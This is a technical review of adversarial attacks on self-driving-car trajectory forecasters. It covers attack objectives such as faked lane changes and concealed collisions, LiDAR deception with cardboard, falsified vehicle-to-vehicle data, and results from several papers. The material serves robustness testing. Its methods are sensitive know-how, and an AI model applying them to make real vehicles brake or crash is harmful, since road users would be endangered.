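# Testing trajectory prediction models for self-driving cars with adversarial attacks

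## What a trajectory forecaster does and what it means to attack one

A trajectory prediction model, or forecaster, is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The car plans its path around these estimates because it has to choose one before it knows what the people around it will do. Most current forecasters are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, and neural networks can give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. An adversarial attack is a search for such inputs. The attacker takes a traffic scene and looks for the small change to one vehicle's recent motion that makes the forecast worst. Researchers run these attacks partly to learn what a malicious driver could do and partly as a stress test, since they can learn little about the worst case from average accuracy on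 recorded traffic.

Forecasting sits between perception and planning. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design for a car with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A detection network draws a three-dimensional box around each object, and a tracker links the boxes from successive frames to give each road user a history of positions. The forecaster uses these histories to predict future positions, and the planner combines the predictions with current positions to choose a path for the self-driving car, called the ego vehicle. Production cars already rely on forecasting, according to *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023). Some newer designs use a single network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, and an attack on a separate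 forecaster does not obviously carry over to them.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which a car, called the adversarial vehicle, drives straight on in the lane beside the ego vehicle. Slight deviations in its recent positions cause the forecaster to predict that it will change lane into the ego vehicle's path, so the planner brakes to let it in. On a highway, braking hard for a car that never moves over can cause a rear-end collision.

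### Inputs, outputs and errors

A forecaster works in fixed time steps of length $\Delta t$. At each step it takes the last $H$ states of every road user in view (the observation horizon) and predicts the next $T$ (the prediction horizon). A state always includes a position, and some models add speed, acceleration or heading. Many also take a map of lanes and road edges as input. The forecast is $\hat Y = M_\theta(X)$, where $X$ is all the observed states and $M_\theta$ is the trained model with parameters $\theta$. Some models return one path per road user, while others return many, either with a probability for each or as equally likely samples, because a car approaching a junction might do several things.

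To score a single path, researchers compare the forecast positions $\hat y^t$ with the positions $y^t$ that the road user went on to occupy:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^t-y^t\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat y^T-y^T\rVert$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step.

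The car in the next lane is driving at 10 m/s, and its position is recorded every half second. Each position is given as metres along the road and metres to the left, measured from where the car is now. Its next three positions are (5, 0), (10, 0) and (15, 0). If the forecaster predicts a lane change and returns (5, 0.6), (10, 1.8) and (15, 3.6), its predictions are 0.6, 1.8 and 3.6 m from the true positions, so the ADE is 6.0/3 = 2.0 m and the FDE is 3.6 m. If it instead predicts that the car will accelerate and returns (5.6, 0), (11.8, 0) and (18.6, 0), the ADE and FDE are the same. An ego vehicle in the lane to the left has good reason to brake in the first case and probably none in the second.

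ADE and FDE cannot tell these two forecasts apart, which is why Zhang and colleagues added four directional measures: average deviation to the left, to the right, forwards and backwards. Each one projects the error at every step onto a unit vector $r^t$ in the chosen direction,

$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y^t-y^t)\cdot r^t ,$$

and takes the line from one true position to the next as "forwards". The leftward deviation is 2.0 m for the imagined lane change and zero for the imagined acceleration. They treat half a lane width, about 1.85 m in their data, as the point beyond which a forecast will probably change what the ego vehicle does, since an average deviation of that size usually puts the last forecast position in another lane. The threshold rests on their own case studies.

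Papers also often report a few coarser measures. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the forecast's endpoint is more than a set distance from the true one. With a threshold of 2 m, both forecasts above count as misses. The off-road rate is the share of forecasts with at least one point off the road, and the collision rate is the share whose path hits a neighbouring road user.

When a model returns many paths, the evaluator has to decide which to score. Zhang and colleagues keep only the most probable one. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, draw 100 samples and average the error over all of them. This choice can determine how bad an attack looks. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 55% to "straight on", which is correct, and 45% to the lane change above, and an attack swaps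 the two figures. The attack raises the ADE of the most probable path from 0 to 2.0 m, but raises the probability-weighted average only from 0.9 to 1.1 m. A planner that weights every path by its probability would respond almost the same way to both forecasts, while one that uses only the most probable path would brake.

### An attack as a constrained search

Formally, an attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the observed states that makes some objective $J$ as large as possible while $\delta$ stays inside a permitted set $C$:

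$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(M_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\delta\in C .$$

The test designer therefore chooses what may change, by how much, and toward what goal. Usually only the adversarial vehicle's past positions may change, or the acceleration and steering that produced them. The most common search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves $\delta$ in the direction that increases $J$ and projects it back into $C$ after each step.

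The perturbation bound limits how much an attack may change a trajectory, and it usually comes from lane geometry. Zhang and colleagues allow each position to move by up to 1 m, because a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.7 m wide has 1 m to spare on either side. Schumann and colleagues assume a 3.5 m lane and get 0.9 m. Neither bound is small for ordinary driving, since at the limit the side of the car touches the lane marking.

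In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead define success in advance, for example as a leftward deviation above some threshold, and search for the smallest change that achieves it.

The objective matters as much as the bound. The literature contains five main kinds, which Schumann and colleagues collect and extend:

- Total error. The attack maximises ADE or FDE and accepts an error in any direction.
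- Sideways or lengthwise error. The attack maximises deviation along one axis, so that a car driving straight seems about to change lane, or a car at steady speed seems about to accelerate.
- A chosen target path. The attacker draws a path and minimises the distance between it and the forecast. This gives the most control, but the range of paths that a forecaster will actually produce for a small change is often narrow.
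- A falsely forecast collision. The attack minimises the closest distance between the forecast for the adversarial vehicle and the ego vehicle's own future positions. The planner sees a crash coming that isn't.
- A concealed collision. Schumann and colleagues introduced this one. Its objective has two parts: one bends the adversarial vehicle's real future path towards the ego vehicle, and the other keeps the forecast close to what it would have been without any attack.

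The last two objectives could have very different consequences on the road. A falsely forecast collision makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily, while a concealed one leaves it driving towards a real crash, possibly until it no longer has room to stop. Total error, the most widely used objective, is the least closely related to harm. Lou and colleagues point out that a forecaster may wrongly predict that a parked car will pull out, producing a large ADE, yet cause no danger if the predicted path never crosses the ego vehicle's.

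Li and colleagues sort objectives more simply, into attacks that make the forecaster mispredict a driver's intention and attacks that only reduce its accuracy. They claim that methods that maximise a continuous score cannot produce the first kind. That seems wrong, because their measure of mispredicted intention is essentially the directional formula above, which Zhang and colleagues had already maximised by gradient descent in 2022, with a faked lane change as their main example.

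### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack computes gradients using the forecaster's internal parameters, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. White-box attacks are generally faster and more reliable, but they assume the attacker has obtained the model. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deceive the manufacturer's engineers, reverse-engineer a car of the same type, or pick a victim that runs open-source software. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) criticizes much research for keeping to the white-box setting although most driving systems are closed to outsiders. An attacker can partly overcome this lack of access by computing the attack on a substitute model, since an attack on one forecaster often works on others trained on similar data.

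The attack of Li and colleagues needs the least information, only a yes or no after each attempt. In their formulation, though, that answer depends on the forecast path and the true future. A person in the next car sees neither, but can see whether the ego vehicle brakes, which reveals the forecast only after the planner has acted on it.

White-box attacks, which require full access to the model, suit stress tests because developers have that access and want the strongest search available. The results are doubtful only when used to estimate what a stranger could do to a car in traffic.

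### How a changed history could reach the forecaster

Most experiments edit the numbers in a recording. In real traffic, something would have to cause those changes, which could happen in three ways.

The adversarial vehicle could drive the altered path. In the attack Zhang and colleagues have in mind, the attacker picks a period a few seconds ahead, predicts how the surrounding traffic will move in it, computes the adversarial trajectory and then follows it exactly, perhaps under software control. Lou and colleagues doubt that anyone could follow a precomputed path so precisely, and add that such paths assume the ego vehicle will keep to a certain speed. Zhang and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism. In their experiments, wrong predictions about the surrounding traffic weakened the attack only slightly, because its effect came mostly from the adversarial vehicle's own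 motion. It remains unclear whether anyone could drive the altered path precisely enough or, more basically, whether a real car could drive it at all.

The attacker could instead deceive the sensors. Lou and colleagues do this without driving a vehicle. They place objects such as sheets of cardboard around a parked car, so that the LiDAR detector gets the car's bounding box slightly wrong from frame to frame and the forecaster infers motion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks, explain why forecasting can make this kind of deception easier. Faking an object within 5 m of a modern LiDAR is difficult, but faking a moving object further away is more practical. The forecaster then extends the fake object's path into a conflict close to the ego vehicle, and the planner brakes hard. But under the survey's rules, a false position has to appear reliably in every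 frame before it can corrupt a forecast, although the tracker can bridge some of the gaps.

Finally, the attacker could alter data after sensing, or data that the car receives from elsewhere. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) passes its perturbations directly to the model's prediction function, and names messages between vehicles and attacks on sensors as ways to introduce them. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) develops such an attack for cars that share what they perceive. The attacker shares false data that shift the apparent position of a car in the adjacent lane, so that it seems to be moving into the victim's lane and the victim brakes, or so that a car on a real collision course seems harmless.

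The attack route determines which changes are fair to test. An attack carried out by driving has to obey the physics of a car, and it changes where the car actually goes next as well as its history. A sensor attack can make a stationary car appear to jump, but only in the ways that the detector misplaces the car's bounding box. An attacker with direct access to the data can enter almost any numbers, but may also have simpler ways to cause a crash. Testing a model on a history that no car could drive therefore gives weak evidence about hostile drivers, though it might still give fair evidence about corrupted data.

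All of these attacks alter the input to a trained model. A backdoor attack, as in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), instead adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves when a particular trigger appears.

### The models and recordings that recur

A few forecasters appear repeatedly in this research. FQA takes only positions as input and returns one path. GRIP++ adds heading, represents the interactions between road users as a graph, and returns one path. Trajectron++ can use a map and returns many paths. It predicts a vehicle's controls and derives positions from them, so a real vehicle could drive any path it forecasts. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) test Trajectron++ and a later model, ADAPT, in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*.

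The recordings differ in setting and in how often they sample motion. The first three rows give the setup used by Zhang and colleagues, who drew 100 random scenes from each dataset, and the last row gives the setup used by Schumann and colleagues in 2025.

| Dataset | Setting | Positions per second | Past positions read | Future positions forecast | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | city streets | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 s |
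| NGSIM | highway | 5 | 15 | 25 | 5 s |
| nuScenes | city streets, with map | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 s |
| L-GAP | driving simulator, one intersection | 10 | 12 | 12 | 1.2 s |

L-GAP is deliberately limited to one situation. Sixteen people in a driving simulator turned left in front of or behind an oncoming automated car, which always went straight at constant speed. The 2025 attacks use 1,024 of these turns. Models make their forecast at the last moment when the oncoming car can still stop before the intersection, so an error is about as serious as it can be. A fifth dataset, rounD, comes from real roundabouts in Germany. In the scenes Schumann and colleagues select from it, the adversarial vehicle tries to enter the roundabout in front of the ego vehicle.

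The effect of shifting a recorded position depends on the sampling interval. If positions are half a second apart, moving one by half a metre changes the implied acceleration at that point by about 4 m/s², which a car can manage. If they are a tenth of a second apart, the same shift changes it by about 100 m/s², which no car can. The same bound in metres can therefore keep trajectories physically plausible on nuScenes but allow impossible ones on L-GAP.

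Scores are also hard to compare between papers. For Trajectron++ on L-GAP with no attack, Schumann and colleagues reported an ADE of 0.115 m in 2025 and 0.473 m in 2026. The second figure is about four times the first, even though the teams overlapped and used the same model and dataset. An error under attack is therefore informative mainly when compared with the unattacked error from the same experiment.

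### How the field has grown

The field is young, and *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) found 17 papers that directly addressed how to measure or improve the robustness of forecasters. Altering the input data was the most common approach to both. Models trained on altered data tended to lose accuracy in ordinary traffic, and most papers presented a single method without testing how it combined with others. The survey's strongest criticism was that most of the work relied on ADE and FDE, which researchers had designed for ordinary conditions and which do not show whether an attack would lead to a collision.

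Later work has filled some of the gaps. Besides the LiDAR attack, the yes-or-no attack and the falsified shared data, researchers have developed attacks that constrain the adversarial vehicle's future as well as its past, and defences that average a forecaster's output over many noisy copies of the input. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses such averaging to derive a guarantee for pedestrian forecasters. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on machines that act in the physical world, lists fifteen attacks on trajectory prediction and planning. Several of these generate whole dangerous scenes, whereas the early work altered one car's history.

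Evaluation metrics have changed more slowly. The 2025 paper by Schumann and colleagues counts collisions, including those along the adversarial vehicle's altered path. But *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which tests models on recordings from real intersections, still reports its results in ADE and FDE. The 2026 smoothing experiments by Schumann and colleagues also use ADE, both to build the attack and to judge the defence.

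## Attacks that shift recorded positions

The simplest way to attack a forecaster is to edit the coordinates it reads. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (2021), Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues used small perturbations to check whether forecasters had learned that people avoid colliding with each other. A year later, Zhang and colleagues published an attack that limits how the altered car may move and uses objectives that correspond to driving manoeuvres. They tested it on the best open-source forecasters of the time. Those models no longer lead the field, so the error figures are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still regularly use the method.

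### How the 2022 attack works

Zhang and colleagues attacked FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes. Only nuScenes includes a map, so they also tested a version of Trajectron++ that takes the map as input on that dataset, for a total of ten model-dataset pairs. They ran the attack separately for six objectives: ADE, FDE, and average deviation to the left, to the right, forwards and backwards.

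The attack may move each past position of the adversarial vehicle by up to 1 m, and the altered trajectory must also resemble real driving. It has to stay within three standard deviations of the mean, calculated over all trajectories in the test data, for each of five quantities: speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each of the two accelerations changes. The check includes three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch, so that the car cannot jump where the real and altered parts meet.

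The resulting limits vary widely between datasets. On NGSIM, the altered car may accelerate by at most 1.5 m/s² along the road and 0.6 m/s² across it. On ApolloScape, the limits are 9.9 and 1.9 m/s². The higher of these is roughly the deceleration of a car in full emergency braking on a dry road. Zhang and colleagues checked the limits by hand and considered them reasonable, but later researchers have disputed that a car could drive the resulting trajectories.

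The search starts from a random set of shifts $\Delta$ to the recorded history $H$. If the altered history breaks any limit, the algorithm shrinks the whole perturbation by a single factor $\theta$, the largest one that satisfies every limit:

$$\max \theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad H+\theta\Delta \text{ within all limits},\quad 0\le\theta\le 1 .$$

Suppose a car is driving straight at constant speed and the proposed shifts imply a sideways acceleration of 2.4 m/s², where the limit is 1.9. Acceleration is proportional to the shifts, so $\theta$ is about 0.8 and every shift shrinks by a fifth. The algorithm then runs the forecaster on the altered history, computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the shifts, and updates them. It does this 100 times and keeps the best result.

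When one shifted position breaks a limit, this rescaling shrinks the shifts to all the others too. The search can therefore miss stronger attacks that the limits allow, so the errors it finds are a lower bound on the worst case.

### How large the errors were

The attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average across the ten pairs, but individual results vary too much for these averages to be very informative. Each cell below gives the ADE in metres before and after the attack.

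| Forecaster | ApolloScape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The increase ranges from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on ApolloScape. GRIP++ was already inaccurate on NGSIM. Without an attack, it placed cars an average of 5.3 m too far back, and an attack designed to push its forecasts forwards only reduced the gap to 3.8 m.

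The directional attacks moved the forecast by an average of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m lengthwise. Zhang and colleagues report that 62.2% of attacks exceeded their threshold of half a lane width, 1.85 m. This figure seems to pool sideways and lengthwise attacks, but the threshold makes sense only for sideways ones. A forecast 1.85 m too far to the left puts a car on or over the lane marking, while one 1.85 m too far ahead is wrong by less than half a car's length. In four of the ten pairs of model and dataset (FQA and GRIP++, each on NGSIM and nuScenes), the average sideways deviation stayed below 1.85 m both to the left and to the right. The faked lane change, the most alarming use of the attack, therefore worked much better on some forecasters than on others.

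Zhang and colleagues tested variations of the attack on ApolloScape. The standard version raised ADE by 239%, and 53.6% of deviations exceeded the threshold. With a bound of 0.2 m, about the width of a tyre, ADE still rose by 86% and FDE by 80%. The forecast moved by an average of 1.31 m sideways and 1.40 m lengthwise, and 27% of deviations were above 1.85 m.

An error of 1.4 m from a shift of 0.2 m sounds like a defect peculiar to neural networks, but plain extrapolation gives almost the same number. Take a forecaster that simply assumes a car will keep its latest speed, which it works out from the last two positions. Move the last position forwards by $b$ and the one before it backwards by $b$. The forecast for step $k$ is then wrong by $b+2kb$, and over $T$ steps the average error is

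$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}(b+2kb)=b\,(T+2).$$

With $b=0.2$ m and the six forecast steps of ApolloScape, this comes to 1.6 m. For a car that was driving at a steady speed, the pattern implies an acceleration of 2.4 m/s², which the lengthwise limits on ApolloScape permit. In the altered record, the car has just gained 0.8 m/s, so a forecaster *should* predict that it will travel further. The test counts that forecast as wrong because it compares it with the recorded future, in which the car drives at its old speed. A good part of the lengthwise error therefore comes from the test's design.

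The same pattern can't explain the sideways result, because the ApolloScape limits across the road are much tighter and rule it out. The forecasts still moved sideways by 1.31 m, so here the networks probably do amplify a small movement more than a straight-line forecast would. That may be reasonable, since a lane change often begins with a slight drift.

A car's planner receives a new forecast at every time step, so an attacker would usually need to distort several in a row. In another variant, the same set of shifts had to worsen every forecast over three seconds. ADE then rose by 142% and FDE by 127%, and the average deviations fell to 0.95 m sideways and 1.55 m lengthwise, with 22% above 1.85 m. The deviations fell because the newest position in one forecast is the second newest in the next, where the same shift tends to have the opposite effect. The car must also keep drifting to fake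 a sideways speed for three seconds, and a bound of 1 m gives it only 2 m to drift across. This limits the faked speed to 0.67 m/s, which plain extrapolation would turn into an average deviation of roughly 1.3 m if the acceleration limits allowed it. The three-second figures are a better guide to the errors a planner might receive than the headline averages, which describe a single forecast.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2022) describes an attack that gives the attacker finer control over the forecast. It minimises the distance between the forecast and a path the attacker has drawn, rather than pushing the forecast as far as possible in some direction. How much control this gives depends on the target. A path close to the original forecast is easy to reach, but a sharp turn may be impossible to produce with any permitted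 change to the recorded positions. The method is useful for stress tests because developers can test for a specific dangerous mistake, such as a forecast that cuts across the ego vehicle's lane.

### Why the most accurate model was not the most robust

Trajectron++ had the lowest ADE on clean ApolloScape and NGSIM data by a wide margin. Under attack, FQA had a lower ADE than Trajectron++ on both datasets, with 5.64 m against 7.11 m on ApolloScape and 7.05 m against 9.64 m on NGSIM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' inputs. FQA relies mostly on the last two positions, so shifting the earlier ones has little effect. Trajectron++ also uses speed and acceleration, which help it predict real traffic, but it derives them from the whole history, so shifting any position changes them.

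FQA's robustness is not much of a virtue, because it comes from ignoring most of the evidence, which also makes FQA forecast curved trajectories poorly. A model that made the same prediction whatever its input would be immune to every attack in this section.

The pattern also depends on whether the extra information comes from the attacked positions. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ with a map was the most accurate model both on clean data and under attack. Zhang and colleagues write that the map reduced ADE by 22% on original trajectories and 31% on perturbed ones, but in their results table it cuts clean ADE by 49%, from 5.31 to 2.69 m, and attacked ADE by 22%, from 8.73 to 6.81 m. (The 31% appears to be the reduction in attacked FDE.) The map therefore helped less under attack than on clean data, and the attack raised ADE by 153% with the map, compared with 64% without it. Whether the map made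 the model more robust depends on whether robustness is measured by this percentage increase or by the error in metres under attack. The error in metres is the relevant measure for a planner, and the map clearly reduces it.

The error under attack hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues removed half of the other road users from the ApolloScape scenes, and then all of them. An attacker therefore loses little by having to guess how the surrounding traffic will move. In a separate test on 75 scenes with GRIP++, an attack that relied on such guesses kept 95% of its strength.

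Some scenes were harder to predict even without an attack. When cars accelerated by more than 1 m/s² on average, ADE was higher than in calmer scenes, by 31% without an attack and 20% with one. These scenes are mostly turns at junctions and stops at stop lines. The models failed to predict from unaltered input that a car approaching a stop sign would stop.

### Attacks without gradients

Zhang and colleagues also built a version for an attacker who can run the forecaster but not see inside it, using particle swarm optimisation. In each round, the algorithm moves ten candidate perturbations, called particles, through the space of permitted shifts. It pulls each particle towards that particle's best position so far and the best position reached by any of the ten. Running 100 rounds takes about 1,000 forecasts. On ApolloScape, the resulting errors were very similar to those of the gradient attack,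 though the perturbations were larger overall.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the small search space. An ApolloScape history has six positions with two coordinates each, so the search covers only twelve numbers, all within tight bounds. Keeping the model secret gives little protection if outsiders can query it freely.

An attacker who cannot query the victim's model could compute the perturbation on a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ApolloScape with all combinations of their three models. To score transfer, they divided the error a perturbation caused on the new model by the error it caused on the model it was made for, and averaged over the six objectives.

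| Model tested | Perturbation made for FQA | Perturbation made for GRIP++ | Perturbation made for Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

Just over 90% of the transferred perturbations raised the error above its unattacked level. The scores are not success rates, and they start above zero because an unattacked forecaster also makes errors. Going by the average errors Zhang and colleagues report, Trajectron++ would score roughly 7 or 8% with no attack, so a score of 16% indicates a weak effect. FQA was the most vulnerable to transferred perturbations, although it resisted perturbations made for it better than the other models did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Trajectron++ resists transfer because it uses features that the other models lack, so a perturbation tuned without those features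 cannot have its full effect.

### A search that needs only yes or no

DTP-Attack, the yes-or-no attack by Li and colleagues, receives even less information. A sideways attack succeeds if it moves the forecast by more than 2 m on average, and a lengthwise attack succeeds if it moves it by more than 3 m. For ADE, the threshold is 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on ApolloScape. Among the histories that meet the threshold, the algorithm looks for the one closest to the original.

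It does so by walking along the boundary between success and failure:

1. It samples random trajectories around the original until one passes. This first one is usually far off and looks nothing like driving.
2. It moves that trajectory towards the original until it is close to the boundary, where the attack would stop working.
3. It takes an *orthogonal step*, a random move at right angles to the line that joins the current trajectory to the original. The distance to the original stays nearly the same, but the search reaches a new part of the boundary. If the new trajectory fails, the algorithm tries again with a slightly shorter step.
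4. It takes a *forward step* straight towards the original, again shortening the step until the result passes.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the forward step has shrunk to almost nothing.

Without the orthogonal step, the search would stop at the first point where the boundary blocked its way forwards, even if a much smaller perturbation lay a little to one side. Li and colleagues measure the difference between the attacked and original trajectories as a mean squared error. In one ApolloScape scene, this difference fell from 9.48 to 4.74 after one query, to 1.20 after 24, and to 0.29 after 2,007.

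Li and colleagues report success rates of 76 to 81% for the directional attacks on GRIP++ and on Trajectron++ without a map, and 41% on Trajectron++ with a map. The attacks on accuracy increased ADE by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. The average perturbation, which they label a mean squared error, was between 0.12 and 0.45. They give these figures in metres, but a mean squared error is in square metres. If the label is correct, the typical shift is the square root, 0.35 to 0.67 m.

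The error factors depend more on the thresholds than on the forecasters. The algorithm stops once the error passes a set threshold, so the ADE under attack ends slightly above it, at 8.27 and 8.15 m on nuScenes without a map and 4.68 and 4.23 m on ApolloScape. The factor of 4.2 is 4.23 m divided by a clean error of 1.00 m, and it would have been larger with a higher threshold. The size of the perturbation is therefore the more meaningful result. The exception is the model that uses a map, whose average ADE under attack was 4.05 m, far below the 7.5 m that counted as success. If that average covers all 100 scenes, the attack must have failed in at least 46 of them. This low average and the 41% success rate are better evidence for the value of a map than the 2022 comparison.

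Li and colleagues also found that their method, DTP-Attack, beat particle swarm search and a simple attack borrowed from image classification. They first ran DTP-Attack to find how large a perturbation it needed, then limited the other two methods to that size. This favours DTP-Attack, which is designed to find the smallest perturbation. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that DTP-Attack is more efficient when the perturbation has to be very small.

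### How realistic is the yes-or-no attack?

Li and colleagues make two claims to realism. The first is that the attack needs so little information that it suits real conditions. But an outside driver cannot see the forecast that determines the yes-or-no answer, and even if the ego vehicle's braking could substitute for it, the number of queries would be a problem. Li and colleagues allowed 1,000 per scene in their main tests and used 2,007 in the ApolloScape scene above. Each query replays the same few seconds of traffic with a slightly different history, which no one can do on a road. An attacker could do it at a desk with a copy of the forecaster, but the copy would also return the predicted path, so the attacker would have no reason to rely on yes-or-no answers alone.

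I would put the method to a different use, if the choice were a developer's: letting the answer be whether the planner brakes.

 Planners often contain hand-written rules that have no gradient, and a search that needs only a yes or no can handle them.

Staying close to the original trajectory helps keep the altered one drivable, but the success rates count against the other claim, that closeness is enough without explicit limits. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered trajectory also passes a check with a vehicle model. They took this check from *SA-Attack* (2024), an earlier attack by three of the same researchers that assumed full knowledge of the forecaster and of every road user's future. The walk keeps only trajectories that meet the threshold, and the average deviations are all just above it. The failure rates were 19 to 24% without a map and 59% with one,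 and most of these failures were probably trajectories that misled the forecaster but that the vehicle model rejected.

### Newer forecasters

Forecasters have changed a good deal since 2022, and there is less evidence on the newer ones. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison with *STEP*, a software platform for testing forecasters under identical conditions. They used recordings from the rounD roundabouts to attack ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer, which is built on the attention layers also used in large language models. Their attack alters the car's controls and computes positions from them, so it is not strictly a position perturbation, but it is the nearest equivalent for these models. The figures are the ADE in metres of the best of six forecast paths, for models trained on rounD.

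| Forecaster | No attack | Attack on itself, 0.25 m bound | Attack on itself, 1 m bound | Attack made for ADAPT, 0.25 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 1.82 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.49 | 14.48 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.23 | 10.21 |

Wayformer was the most accurate model on clean data, but under attack even the best of its six predicted paths missed by 10 m. ADAPT lost only about 34% of its accuracy at the largest bound. The error of a fourth model, FJMP, rose from 2.02 m to around 12.6 m under attacks made for the other models. Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker would not need the victim's model, because a perturbation tuned to a similar one works as well.

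However, quadrupling the bound makes no difference to AutoBot or Wayformer, and neither does the choice of model to attack. An optimised attack normally gets stronger with a larger bound and works best on the model it was optimised for, as it does here for ADAPT. When neither holds, the damage may come from something that all the altered trajectories share. The attack smooths every trajectory to keep its curvature and acceleration reasonable, and Schumann and colleagues suggest that this smoothing explains why ADAPT sometimes got slightly better under attacks made for other models. The same processing might be making AutoBot and Wayformer less accurate. Putting the same recordings through the same steps without any adversarial change would settle this. Until someone does that, the 10 m errors are poor evidence of how sensitive these models are to an attacker, though a model that failed after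 light smoothing would also have a serious problem.

Training data also affected the results. When Wayformer was trained only on Argoverse2, a large and varied dataset recorded mostly in the United States, its error on the German roundabouts was higher without an attack, at 3.21 m, but rose only to about 8.3 m under attack.

In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) attacked a language model that predicts vehicle trajectories. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 on highway recordings converted to text, which gave one vehicle's speed and past positions and the type, speed and distance of its nearest neighbours. The model predicts the vehicle's positions for the next four seconds and whether it will change lane. The attack changes one number about the surrounding vehicles, such as a sideways speed. It chooses the new value by differential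 evolution, a search that combines and mutates candidate values and keeps the most damaging ones. The position error rose by 29%, and the F1 score for lane changes, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 12%.

These effects are mild compared with the others in this section, but the attacker had only a single number to work with, and it did not describe the vehicle whose path the model was forecasting. They suggest that this model's forecasts depend more on neighbouring vehicles than those of the 2022 forecasters did. Wang and Liu also compared versions with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters and found signs of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Longer fine-tuning seemed to make the model more vulnerable, while training it to write out its reasoning before answering made it more resistant.

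Generative forecasters draw random hidden variables and turn each draw into a different possible future. The gradient therefore changes with every draw, which makes the attacker's search noisy. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes a remedy from earlier work, which is to attack the forecast that comes from the most likely hidden values instead of sampling them. There is little evidence on diffusion models, which produce a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. The closest result is *Off the Rails* (2026), an attack on DiffusionDrive, which plans the ego vehicle's own path from camera images by scoring a set of candidate paths and picking one. Barely visible changes to the images made it pick a dangerous candidate, which in some scenes ran into the vehicle ahead. This shows a weakness in the scoring, but it is little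 evidence of whether a diffusion forecaster would be misled by a car whose recorded positions were off by half a metre.

### Comparing model families at real intersections

The type of model might be a better guide to robustness than accuracy is. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, from May 2026, compares three types on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany: a plain feedforward network, a transformer, and a network trained by adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to tell the first one's paths from those of human drivers. All three predict the future path of the ego vehicle itself, so the paper tests learned driving more than forecasting of other road users. The team ran the models live in an Audi test car, without letting them control it.

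The models had nearly the same ADE on clean data, below 0.07 m. A single gradient step raised it to between 1.1 and 1.5 m. Ten steps of projected gradient descent raised the final error to between 5.3 and 8.0 m:

| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 5.30 m | 7.99 m | 5.88 m |
| Transformer | 6.80 m | 5.36 m | 6.81 m |
| Adversarial imitation | 5.85 m | 7.97 m | 5.27 m |

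The Ingolstadt team write that the feedforward network degraded the most, but it was the most robust of the three models at the first crossing. Each model did best at one of the three crossings. With so few crossings and such irregular differences, the results don't support ranking the models.

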